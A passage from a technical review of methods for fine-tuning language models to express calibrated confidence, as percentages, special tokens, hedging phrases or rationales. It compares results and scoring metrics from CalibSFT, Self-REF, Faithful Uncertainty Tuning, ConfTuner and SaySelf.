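| Original model, no training | None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.344 |
| None | All | 43.6% | 0.746 | 0.210 | 0.174 |
| All | All | 58.5% | 0.767 | 0.190 | 0.169 |
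| Right only | Right only | 59.9% | 0.776 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| Right only (CalibSFT) | All | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.173 | 0.142 |

CalibSFT had the best confidence scores, but masking the wrong solutions barely improved accuracy. The version trained on every solution, half of them wrong, was just as accurate. Large drops in accuracy like Instruct-T5's are therefore not inevitable, although the two experiments differ too much to show why Qwen3-8B did not have them.

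Using only right answers for both parts gave the highest accuracy and an AUROC only 0.023 below CalibSFT's. A training set of right answers can work if their labels vary enough. The labels here ranged from 0.51 to 1.00, whereas in Cacioli's failed experiment, nearly all the right answers that passed the filter had the same label.

The averages combine very different results on easy and hard tests. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition where the model solved about 35% of the problems, CalibSFT cut ECE from 0.528 to 0.066. On GSM8K, where the model solved about 95%, ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. Nearly all of that error must be underconfidence, because a model that is right 95% of the time can't be very overconfident on average. The confidence labels in the training set averaged 0.50, so the model learned a level of confidence that suited hard problems much better than easy ones. GPT-3 had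 the same problem when it was trained on difficult sums and then tested on easier questions.

### Changes in accuracy when only the confidence is trained

Training Qwen3-8B on the confidence alone lowered its accuracy by almost 16 points, even though the loss didn't include its solutions. The model uses the same weights to reason and to state its confidence, so training it on the confidence can also change how it reasons, and the loss did nothing to prevent that.

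In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, however, the same kind of loss improved accuracy. Training on GSM8K questions raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 68.7% to 71.3% on GSM8K and from 41.2% to 56.6% on MATH-500, a harder set. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 1.4 to 4.8 points on three tests. Llama's replies also became longer, especially when its confidence was low. On GSM8K, 20% of its replies included some checking of the work, up from less than 1.5% before training.

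It isn't clear how much of the accuracy gain came from learning about confidence. Llama trained on random labels scored only 2.1 points lower on GSM8K than Llama trained on correct labels, and still slightly higher than the original model. With about 1,320 test questions, that 2.1-point difference could be due to chance. The gain on MATH-500 is too large to be due to chance, but the random-label test covered only GSM8K.

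Accuracy also depended on where the model stated its confidence. When Llama stated it before reasoning, its accuracy fell below the original model's. The drop was much larger without a penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities in the reasoning and answer. When the confidence came last, Llama did well without the penalty. But Qwen3-8B also stated its confidence last, so the order can't explain why its accuracy fell.

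Hosseini and colleagues also trained with a loss on confidence labels alone, and this shortened the models' reasoning even though nobody asked the models for a confidence at test time. Training on confidence alone can evidently make reasoning longer or shorter and raise or lower accuracy, so developers need to measure accuracy again afterwards.

If the loss includes solutions, the model's accuracy can depend on who wrote them. In *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K cut its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions the model had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. The supplied solutions were presumably just as correct, but further from the model's usual way of reasoning.

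### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues designed CalibSFT as a first stage before reinforcement learning, which can reward a stated confidence only if the model writes it. RLCR, introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), and the method in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) both score replies that the model samples during training. Suppose a model writes "30%" in one reply out of 1,000, and training samples eight replies per question. "30%" will then appear for fewer than one question in 100, so training will rarely reward it even where it would be the best number. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the training text contains the number. Starting with supervised fine-tuning isn't always necessary, though. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone on Llama 3 8B, which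 mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or more out of 10 before training and used a much wider range afterward.

Combining the two stages has a clear benefit in Wang and colleagues' main results for Qwen3-8B. The general tests are eight question sets outside mathematics, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | General accuracy | General AUROC | General ECE |
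|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT alone matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics but had a lower AUROC. On the general tests, it ranked answers worse than the original model did. Using both stages gave the best AUROC and ECE on both groups of tests. It also corrected the underconfidence on GSM8K, where ECE was 0.028.

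Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other reinforcement learning methods. Starting from CalibSFT improved the average AUROC, Brier score and ECE with all four, on both groups of tests. The improvement was less consistent on individual benchmarks, where ECE fell in 61 of 80 comparisons. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on the mathematics tests and 1.5 on the general tests.

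When a statistical guarantee had to keep the error rate at or below 10%, a model trained with RLCR alone could answer 31.4% of mathematics questions, and one trained with both stages could answer 62.6%. Sampling 50 answers per question for the extra stage took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 that RLCR itself needed. The fine-tuning took only about nine GPU-hours, and developers can reuse the samples for other methods that start from the same model.

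An earlier attempt to combine the stages reduced accuracy more. Before RLCR, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 500 examples, each containing the model's own solution followed by a discussion of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, accuracy in mathematics was about the same with fine-tuning (72.2%) as without it (72.7%). On other subjects, accuracy was 43.8% with fine-tuning, compared with 50.9% without it and 47.8% for the original model, although ECE on those subjects improved from 0.25 to 0.18.

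Damani and colleagues suspect that the first stage made the model forget some of what it knew. Training on text the model did not write may be part of the reason, since CalibSFT keeps the model's own replies and changes only the confidence stated in them. But the two experiments used different models and training sets, and neither tested this explanation.

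## Percentages or hedging words as the training target

A training example can express the same confidence as "70%", as a 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, as "high", or as "It's probably Canberra." The choice affects how finely a model can separate its answers by confidence, how researchers score them, and how readers interpret them. Readers are most likely to misunderstand confidence expressed in words.

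| Format | What it can express | How researchers score it | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 101 levels, though models often use only a few | Directly | A number with a fixed meaning |
| Digit from 0 to 9 | Ten levels | As ninths, so 6 means 67% | A number that needs a key |
| Ordered labels, such as high, medium and low | Usually three to five levels | By AUROC, or by ECE after giving each label a value | A rough ranking |
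| Hedges in the sentence | Many shades of doubt, without fixed values | A person or a second model turns the wording into a number | Ordinary language, open to interpretation |
| Two special tokens | Two levels in the text, with a continuous score behind them | From the probabilities of the two tokens | Little, unless software interprets the token |

Coarse scales raise the Brier score only slightly. With five equal bins, such as those of Hager and colleagues, 61% and 79% both become "high confidence". If a reader takes the phrase to mean 70%, the middle of the bin, the expected Brier score of either answer rises by 0.09², or 0.008. When probabilities are spread evenly over bins of width w, the average increase is w²/12, which is 0.003 for five bins and 0.009 for three. Losing the ranking within each bin can matter more, because a user with time to check only some of the "high confidence"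 answers can't tell which are at 61% and which at 79%.

### Special tokens for software

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, added two new tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident". Their method is called Self-REF. The model answers each training question, and the training text adds the confident token if the answer is right and the unconfident token if it is wrong. As in CalibSFT, the loss leaves out the wrong answers themselves. After fine-tuning, a program computes

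$$c = \frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}.$$

This gives a continuous score from two-valued labels, because cross-entropy trains the model to assign each label a probability that matches how often it occurs. A person who reads only the generated text sees one of two tokens and doesn't see the score.

Chuang and colleagues used the score for routing, in which a small model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger one. The table shows the share of questions that Llama 3 8B had to pass to the larger model for the pair to match Llama 3 70B's accuracy.

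| Source of the confidence | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Probability of the answer, after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Written number, without fine-tuning | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |

Self-REF was clearly best for routing, but its calibration is doubtful. On MMLU, it had an ECE of 0.040 and a Brier score of 0.320. A perfectly calibrated model's Brier score can't exceed 0.25, the maximum of acc × (1 − acc), so the low ECE probably comes from errors that cancelled within bins. The mismatch was greater on GSM8K, with an ECE of 0.019 and a Brier score of 0.400. Self-REF's confidence score is useful for choosing which questions to pass on, but developers shouldn't read it as a probability.

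Much of the gain on MMLU also came from training on MMLU. After training on OpenbookQA alone, Llama had to abstain on 70% of MMLU questions. The experiment doesn't show whether new tokens work better than ordinary words, because none of the four baselines trained a model to write "sure" or "unsure" using the same labels.

### From a probability to a phrase and back

Researchers need a table to convert confidence labels into hedging phrases for training, and they need to convert the model's phrases back into numbers to score it. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur, 2024) takes its table from a survey in which people matched phrases with probabilities.

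| Probability | Phrases |
|---|---|
| 100% | certain |
| 87–99% | almost certain, highly likely |
| 75–86% | very good chance, likely |
| 63–74% | I believe, probably, probable |
| 40–62% | chances are about even |
| 18–39% | I doubt, unlikely |
| 2–17% | little chance, chances are slight, improbable, highly unlikely |
| 0–1% | impossible |

For scoring, each phrase stands for the middle of its range. An answer labeled 76% becomes "likely", and "likely" becomes 80.5%.

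Other researchers use different tables. "Likely" means 55–70% in Eikema and colleagues' table, which is based on a meta-analysis of studies of such phrases, and 75% in the table that *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) took from a 1990 study. If the answers a model marked "likely" had a 62.5% chance of being right, the model would be well calibrated by Eikema and colleagues' table but 18 points overconfident by Chaudhry and colleagues'. To interpret a calibration score for hedges, readers therefore need to know which table was used.

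### Readers disagree about the words

The tables differ partly because people interpret hedging words differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compares language models with people and pools several human studies. In one of those studies, the middle half of the readings of "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. The spread is larger for "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

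Disagreement of this size adds far more error than coarse bins do. If an answer has a probability p of being right and a reader takes the hedge to mean r, the reader's expected Brier score rises by (r − p)². For example, if a model writes "possible" for an answer with a 42% chance of being right and the reader takes it to mean 89%, the score rises by 0.22, more than 60 times the average increase from sorting probabilities into five bins.

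People agree more on the order of the phrases than on the probabilities they express. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned numbers to 14 expressions attached to statements that nobody could check. Their answers varied for each expression, but overall they rose steadily as the expressions became more confident. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that five expressions ("very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely") are consistent enough across studies to serve as a standard scale. Hedges can therefore rank confidence roughly even where they convey probabilities poorly.

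Training in probability doesn't seem to make people agree on what hedging words mean. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found agreement on extreme words such as "always" and "impossible" but no consensus on the words between them, even among statisticians. The values people gave to opposite phrases didn't add up to 100% either, so a table that converts phrases to percentages can't set "unlikely" at 100% minus the value of "likely". Interpretations also vary with language and culture. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely ?* (2022) cites a study in which German accountants gave lower values than American ones to the probability phrases in international accounting standards. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event it describes is common.

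A table may also need narrower probability ranges for choosing a phrase than for interpreting one. According to *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), people allow a wider range for a phrase when someone else uses it than when they use it themselves. Chaudhry and colleagues use the same ranges for choosing and interpreting phrases.

Free-form hedges are harder still, because no table can list them all. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* collected five ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. It kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the mean that reliable raters gave for that level of confidence. About two-thirds of ratings would normally fall in such a range, but only 12,762 of the 50,000 did, and only 1,622 sentences kept three or more ratings. Careless raters explain some of this,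 but real disagreement must too. The paper notes that both 30% and 70% are reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

The same study trained a small model to turn hedged sentences into numbers. Measured on sentences where raters agreed fairly well, the model's root-mean-square error against the human averages was about 7 points, compared with 14 to 17 points for GPT-5, depending on the prompt. Asking a large model to score hedges, as most of the researchers below do, therefore introduces additional error.

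### Hedges from the model's own true-or-false judgement

Chaudhry and colleagues took their labels from the model's assessment of its own answers. Google's Gemini 1.0 answered each question four times. A second prompt then asked it whether each answer was true or false, and the raw label was

$$c = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}.$$

They corrected the scale with isotonic regression, using 2,000 graded questions from TriviaQA or 1,000 from AmbigQA, another set of factual questions. They then took the matching phrase from the table above. They also capped the number of examples in each probability range, which prevents the excess of near-certain labels that spoiled Cacioli's first attempt. The training sets had between about 4,000 and 12,600 examples. Removing the wrong answers did not significantly change the results, so they kept them.

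The experiment used two sizes of Gemini, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. On 7,993 test questions from TriviaQA and 898 from AmbigQA, the fine-tuned models wrote well-calibrated hedges whichever version they started from. Before fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned versions' true-or-false judgements were worse calibrated than the base versions', so the isotonic correction seems to have compensated for the difference.

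This is good evidence that a model can learn to use a set of phrases consistently. It is weaker evidence that readers will understand those phrases as intended, because the test converted each phrase back to a percentage with the same table that had produced the training data. A person who understands "likely" as 60% would find the same model overconfident.

Chaudhry and colleagues also left out a third dataset, TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to mislead people. Gemini's judgements of its own answers were poorly calibrated there, and isotonic regression on 100 graded questions didn't improve them enough. The method is therefore untested on the kind of question where a model's self-assessment is least reliable.

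They tried the hedge in three positions: before the answer, after it, and inside a sentence that another language model had rewritten. Placing it after the answer gave the lowest calibration error. This may be because the model then chooses an answer before stating its confidence in it. When the hedge comes first, the model has to commit to a confidence before it has an answer, and the hedge can change which answer it gives. Most of the rewritten sentences in their examples have the same problem because they also put the hedge first, as in "I doubt that it is UMG".

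The results apply best to answers that make a single claim, because one true-or-false judgement then gives one probability and one hedge. If a paragraph makes ten claims and seven are right, the reader can't tell which seven from a single "probably" at the end.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues' method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), needs no answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The confidence in an answer is the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. A table converts this confidence into one of nine hedging phrases, from "impossible" (up to 10%) to "certain" (above 90%).

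Suppose the model answers "Sydney" eight times and "Canberra" twice when asked for the capital of Australia. Each "Sydney" matches seven of the other nine answers (78%), so it gets the phrase "quite likely". Each "Canberra" matches one of the other nine (11%), so it gets "almost impossible". The training set then contains eight copies of "It is quite likely that the capital is Sydney" and two of "It is almost impossible that the capital is Canberra."

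FUT trains a model to express its own confidence faithfully, but that confidence may be inaccurate. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently wrong model will still sound sure, and they leave accuracy to other stages of training.

The benefit is that the answers should stay the same. Let f be the procedure that adds a hedge to an answer y. The hedged replies then have the distribution

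$$p_f(r) = \sum_{y:\, f(y) = r} p(y \mid x).$$

Because f never changes the answer, the replies that name Sydney keep a total probability of 80%. Each answer, right or wrong, appears in the training set about as often as the model already gives it, so training should leave the proportions almost unchanged. This works only if the samples are unbiased, because greedy decoding would have put "Sydney" in every example.

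Eikema and colleagues trained three models on 5,654 factual questions from PopQA. They compared two versions of FUT, one with the hedge within the answer sentence and one with a short sentence such as "It is likely." after the answer. The scores measure faithfulness, where 1 is perfect and a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
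| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, with a prompt asking for hedges | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, hedge after the answer | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FUT, hedge woven in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

OLMo 2 13B scored almost as well on two other question sets, with 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA for woven hedges. Training changed its answers little. Eikema and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning and compared how often each meaning appeared before and after training. The frequencies differed about as much as they did between two sets of samples from the original model. Accuracy fell, though, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points depending on the dataset and version.

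In Eikema and colleagues' tests, hedges woven into the answer scored better than hedges placed after it in all three models, the reverse of what Chaudhry and colleagues found. With OLMo 2 13B, 196 of 932 replies with the hedge at the end scored below 0.5, compared with 50 of those with woven hedges. Eikema and colleagues suggest that natural phrasing is easier for a model to learn. The two groups used different models and measured different things, so neither result settles where a hedge should go. In ConfTuner's tests with percentages, stating the confidence before the answer was slightly worse.

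The low end of the scale produces strange sentences. On PopQA, 34% of OLMo 2 13B's woven replies used "impossible" and 20% used "almost impossible". If none of the other nine samples agrees with the model's answer, the table assigns that answer the word "impossible". A reader would take "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed *Two of Us*" as a denial, but it is a weak guess. "My best guess is Roger Michell, but I'm very unsure" would express the same number more clearly.

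FUT worked equally well with a different set of phrases, scoring 0.80, so a model can learn either vocabulary, much as GPT-3 learned to use Lin and colleagues' five arbitrary names. But Eikema and colleagues also gave the new phrases to GPT-5, which judged how decisive the replies sounded, so the score doesn't show that people would understand both sets equally well.

A numerical version scored slightly higher than the woven hedges, at 0.81 on PopQA and 0.78 on the other two sets. This is a limited comparison of numbers with words, because an extra output layer produced the numbers, rather than the model writing them as text. The numbers were also scored directly, while GPT-5 had to interpret the hedges first.

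### Training on percentages and asking for words

Li and colleagues tested whether a model trained to state its confidence in one format can use another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with ConfTuner to give percentages, then asked it either to answer "high", "medium" or "low" or simply to express its uncertainty. In the second case, it wrote hedges such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", which GPT-4o converted into percentages. The scores are averages over five datasets.

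| Format requested | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.592 | 0.674 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| High, medium or low | 0.572 | 0.651 | – | – |
| Free hedges | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.191 | 0.148 |

The three labels have no ECE because Li and colleagues didn't assign them values. Training on percentages improved the ranking in all three formats, so the model must have learned something more general than which digits to write. The small drop from 0.674 to 0.651 is about what you would expect from a scale with so many ties.

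Calibration carried over less well. On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, ECE was 0.041 with percentages and 0.164 with free hedges. Some of that difference may come from GPT-4o interpreting the hedges on a different scale from the one Llama had learned. Before training, Llama's hedges had a lower ECE than its percentages, so asking an untrained model for a number isn't always better.

Average AUROC also fell for the other two models, from 0.686 with numbers to 0.629 with the three labels for Qwen, and from 0.681 to 0.664 for Ministral. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Ministral's AUROC with the labels was exactly 0.5, which is what it would get by giving every answer the same label.

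*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* trained Qwen3-8B directly on hedges, with uneven results. The training questions came from SimpleQA, a difficult factual test. On NQ-Open, which the training didn't include, AUROC rose from 0.501 to 0.733 and ECE fell from 0.440 to 0.284. On other SimpleQA questions, AUROC rose only from 0.479 to 0.577, and ECE stayed very high, at 0.755. Prompting the original model to hedge when unsure worked better on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.663 and an ECE of 0.715.

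None of these experiments trains one model on the same labels in both formats, but Lin and colleagues did so with GPT-3, and neither format was consistently better. For a developer, the main practical advantages of percentages are that researchers can score them without a table or a judge and readers don't have to guess what they mean. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on percentages can still express its confidence in words when a user prefers them, although the developer would have to check the calibration of those words separately.

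### Long answers with many claims

A paragraph has no single right answer, so Band and colleagues judge it by its effect on a reader. After reading the paragraph, the reader answers a related question and says how likely that answer is to be right. The paragraph's confidence is well calibrated if the reader's probabilities match how often the reader's answers are right.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, beginning with supervised fine-tuning:

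1. They turned 10,000 TriviaQA questions into requests for a paragraph on the topic.
2. Llama, with a few examples in its prompt, wrote eight paragraphs for each request.
3. Anthropic's Claude 2 summarised the eight in one paragraph and gave each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If six of the eight named the same designer, for example, the summary might give that claim 75%.
4. They fine-tuned Llama to write the summary when given only the request.

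The confidence stated for each claim in these summaries is based on agreement about that claim, so this stage doesn't need the correct answers. The second stage is reinforcement learning, where the reward is the log of the probability that a simulated reader assigns to the correct answer. This reward is a proper scoring rule.

The table shows ECE with Claude as the reader. Jeopardy contains quiz questions, SciQ science exam questions, and BioASQ biomedical questions. In a separate test, the biographies, Claude checked every factual claim in paragraphs about 500 people.

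| Text | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without confidence statements | 0.388 | 0.379 | 0.449 | 0.625 | 0.619 |
| Eight summaries in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.257 | 0.254 | 0.324 | 0.476 | – |
| Supervised stage | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.313 | 0.389 | 0.301 |
| Supervised stage, then reinforcement learning | 0.108 | 0.088 | 0.213 | 0.342 | 0.266 |
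| Claude's summaries themselves | 0.112 | 0.104 | 0.295 | 0.374 | – |

The supervised stage accounts for 58% to 90% of the total reduction in ECE from the first row, depending on the test. But the first row is an easy baseline because Band and colleagues treated text without confidence statements as 100% confident. Its ECE therefore equals its error rate, and almost any hedging would lower the ECE. Putting eight example summaries in the prompt is a harder baseline to beat. Fine-tuning was clearly better than this prompting on three of the four question sets, but on SciQ it lowered ECE only from 0.324 to 0.313.

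The last row helps explain why. The fine-tuned model came within 0.02 of the summaries on SciQ and BioASQ, so it had learned nearly all it could from them. The summaries were badly calibrated on these subjects because Llama often repeated the same wrong claims across its paragraphs. Reinforcement learning, which used the right answers in training, did better than the summaries on all four sets.

The results held with human readers. On TriviaQA, their ECE was 0.163 after the supervised stage alone and 0.116 after reinforcement learning as well. But these readers were unusually careful. Band and colleagues tested 117 crowdworkers on unambiguous examples, selected 15, and later dropped five whose answers disagreed too much with Claude's. They told the readers to take the text literally, and many of its confidence statements were percentages. Even so, the correlation between readers' confidence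 was only 0.72 for text from the supervised stage, and 0.89 after reinforcement learning.

In the biographies, the model mixed percentages with hedges such as "I am uncertain whether". After the supervised stage, 44.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 38.1% for the version trained without confidence statements. Band and colleagues attribute the difference to vaguer claims, which are more often true. The share of correct claims can therefore rise when a model gives less information, even if its knowledge and calibration haven't changed.

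## Training models to explain why they are unsure

A reader who sees a confidence of 40% knows the answer may be wrong but not what to check. A rationale, a sentence or two explaining why the model is or isn't sure, could help the reader decide. Writing the rationale first could also improve the stated confidence, because text the model has just written, such as a rival answer, can influence the number it gives. But a model can also learn to write plausible rationales that have little to do with how it arrives at the number.

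### How SaySelf makes its training data

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained Mistral-7B to write an answer, a rationale and a confidence from 1 to 10, in that order. They built the training set from 90,000 HotpotQA questions:

1. Mistral answered each question 100 times, with its reasoning, at a temperature of 1.2 to make the responses varied.
2. A program converted the responses to embeddings and put those with a similarity of at least 0.9 in the same cluster. It kept one response from each cluster, chosen at random.
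3. The researchers compared these responses with the reference answer and removed every question for which none was correct.
4. The correct response became the training answer. Its label came from the size of its cluster.
5. GPT-4 read the responses from the different clusters and wrote a first-person account of why they disagreed.

If the correct cluster has S of the N responses, the label is

$$c = \mathrm{round}\!\left(10\,\frac{S}{N}\right),$$

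so a correct cluster of 62 responses gives a confidence of 6. This is agreement, measured only for correct answers. The clusters group whole responses, so correct answers reached by different reasoning could fall into different clusters, and the label would then be too low.

The prompt gave GPT-4 the frequency of each response and marked the correct one. It instructed GPT-4 to write one to three sentences as Mistral, without mentioning correctness or that there were several responses. The prompt included an example about the husband of an actress in the film *Sky High*. The response marked correct named Kelly Preston and made up 6% of the samples, while 33% named Kristen Bell and 17% Kelly Clarkson. The rationale in the example cited "a high probability that the actress is Kristen Bell, instead of Kelly Preston".

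A training example like this would teach Mistral to answer with Preston's husband, argue that it probably has the wrong actress, and then state a confidence of 1. The answer comes from the answer key, but the rationale describes the samples. On its own, Mistral would more often answer with Bell, and the supervised training set has no examples of what to write after a wrong answer.

For a question q, answer s, rationale r and confidence c, the supervised loss is

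$$-\log P(s\mid q)-\log P(r\mid s,q)-\log P(c\mid s,r,q).$$

The last term allows the confidence to depend on the rationale but doesn't require it to. A reinforcement learning stage then gives each reply a reward of 1 − 2(z − c)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The trained model writes all three parts in a single reply, without drawing samples. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the answer depended on when the town with the Howard Centre was founded. The model wrote that it was unsure where the centre was. It rated Letchworth (founded in 1903) as more likely than Welwyn Garden City (1920), and Cambridge as very unlikely. The Howard Centre is in Welwyn Garden City, so the model favoured the wrong town, but a reader could still tell from its rationale which fact to look up.

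### A score that rewards exaggeration

To find out whether the rationales improved the numbers, Xu and colleagues trained a version without them. They also tested the supervised stage alone. They report the results as ECE, but the formula they print is

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\lvert \mathbb{I}(a)-\mathrm{conf}(a)\rvert,$$

where the indicator is 1 or 0. This formula has no bins. It averages the absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. If a model is right 70% of the time, writing 100% after every answer scores 0.30, which counts as better than the 0.42 for a truthful 70%. Ordinary ECE would be 0.30 for the first model and zero for the second.

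The last column of the table shows what the full method would have scored by writing either 0% or 100% after every answer, whichever is better given its accuracy.

| Test | Full method | Supervised stage only | No rationales | Always 0% or always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.356 | 0.370 | 0.375 | 0.359 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.337 | 0.389 | 0.361 | 0.465 |
| StrategyQA | 0.391 | 0.395 | 0.394 | 0.404 |
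| FEVER | 0.370 | 0.390 | 0.385 | 0.461 |
| HaluEval | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.429 | 0.158 |
| ParaRel | 0.327 | 0.363 | 0.473 | 0.368 |

The full method has the best score of the three trained versions on every test, and the rationales seem to help most on HaluEval and ParaRel. But on HotpotQA, the model could have matched its score by always stating 0% confidence. On HaluEval, where it was right 84% of the time, it could have scored much better by always stating 100%. The version without rationales was right on only 77% of HaluEval questions, and this lower accuracy would also have worsened its score.

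These figures can't be lower than the ordinary ECE for the same answers, because binning lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The trained models may therefore be better calibrated than they appear in the table, and the differences between them may not reflect calibration. In another test, Xu and colleagues changed the reward to equal the model's stated confidence when it was right and the negative of that confidence when it was wrong, which encourages extreme numbers. On ParaRel, the score barely changed, from 0.327 to 0.332, although AUROC fell from 0.682 to 0.505.

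AUROC doesn't have this flaw, and it shows an even stronger advantage for the rationales. Across the six tests, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 for the full method, from 0.57 to 0.65 for the supervised stage alone, and from 0.46 to 0.50 without rationales. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the ranking more than the printed "ECE" suggests.

The result without rationales is suspiciously poor, though. That model trained on confidence labels and apparently went through the same reinforcement stage, yet its confidence was no better than chance even on HotpotQA. ConfTuner did far better on HotpotQA without rationales, although it used a different model. Something other than the missing rationales may have hurt the result, in which case the comparison overstates how much rationales help.

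SaySelf doesn't isolate the effect of rationales on supervised fine-tuning, because it tests no version that omits both the rationales and the reinforcement stage. The closest comparison is with a baseline that Xu and colleagues trained on agreement labels alone. On HotpotQA, that baseline scored 0.383 on the printed metric and 0.496 on AUROC, compared with 0.370 and 0.652 for SaySelf's supervised stage.

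A test with unanswerable questions avoids the problem with the metric. The full method's average confidence was 74% on questions that had an answer in the accompanying text and 50% on those that didn't. This 24-point gap was the largest of the seven methods tested, and the next largest was 13 points. The baseline trained on agreement labels had a gap of one point.

### A weaker result on other models

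SaySelf helped much less when Li and colleagues retrained it on the three models they used for ConfTuner. They measured calibration with ordinary ECE, using ten bins. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, SaySelf | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SaySelf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.249 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.616 | 0.619 |
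| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.406 | 0.522 | 0.574 |

ECE fell slightly for all three models, but only Ministral became noticeably better at ranking its answers.

Two features of this test put SaySelf at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues reused SaySelf's training set, which presumably describes Mistral-7B's uncertainty rather than that of the models they were training. They also prompted the models for a response of one or two sentences followed by a confidence, using examples that contained no rationale. If a rationale helps because the model writes it before stating its confidence, this prompt removed the benefit. The results still suggest that training a model on rationales does little if the model doesn't write them when it answers.

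### An explanation or a plausible story

Xu and colleagues also measured whether the rationales were faithful. For each test question, they sampled and clustered the model's responses again, and GPT-4 rated how well the rationale explained the disagreements among them. SaySelf had the highest average rating on five of the six datasets, including 8.3 out of 10 on HotpotQA, where the other methods scored between 5.1 and 6.7. It scored 5.5 on the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA, where the best baseline scored 8.1. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower score to noise, because those questions usually produce only one or two clusters.

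GPT-4 both wrote the training rationales and graded the results. The grading prompt contained the same *Sky High* rationale as the writing prompt, as an example that deserves a 9. It thus presented the style that SaySelf had learned to imitate as nearly perfect. The baselines were not trained on this style and were only asked to explain their confidence.

To address this concern, Xu and colleagues had two PhD students rate 200 cases using the same instructions as GPT-4. The rank correlation between the students' average ratings and GPT-4's was 0.89, which is good evidence that GPT-4's ratings don't just reflect its own biases. But because the students followed the same instructions, the check can't show whether those instructions favour SaySelf's style. It also can't show whether a rationale influenced the confidence, because the students only compared the rationale with samples.

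The grading prompt also often misses omissions, at least with a smaller model as the judge. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) used it to have Qwen2.5-7B compare pairs of summaries of a model's sampled answers. The judge chose a good summary over one with altered facts in 99.0% of cases, but over one that was accurate and left out some possibilities in only 47.9%. GPT-4 may well be a better judge, but missing alternatives matter in an explanation of doubt.

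Kirchhof and colleagues developed a stricter test called SelfReflect. It takes a new sampled answer, hides one word, and has a judge model predict the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 other samples. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two predictions should match. The score is the average distance between them, so a lower score is better.

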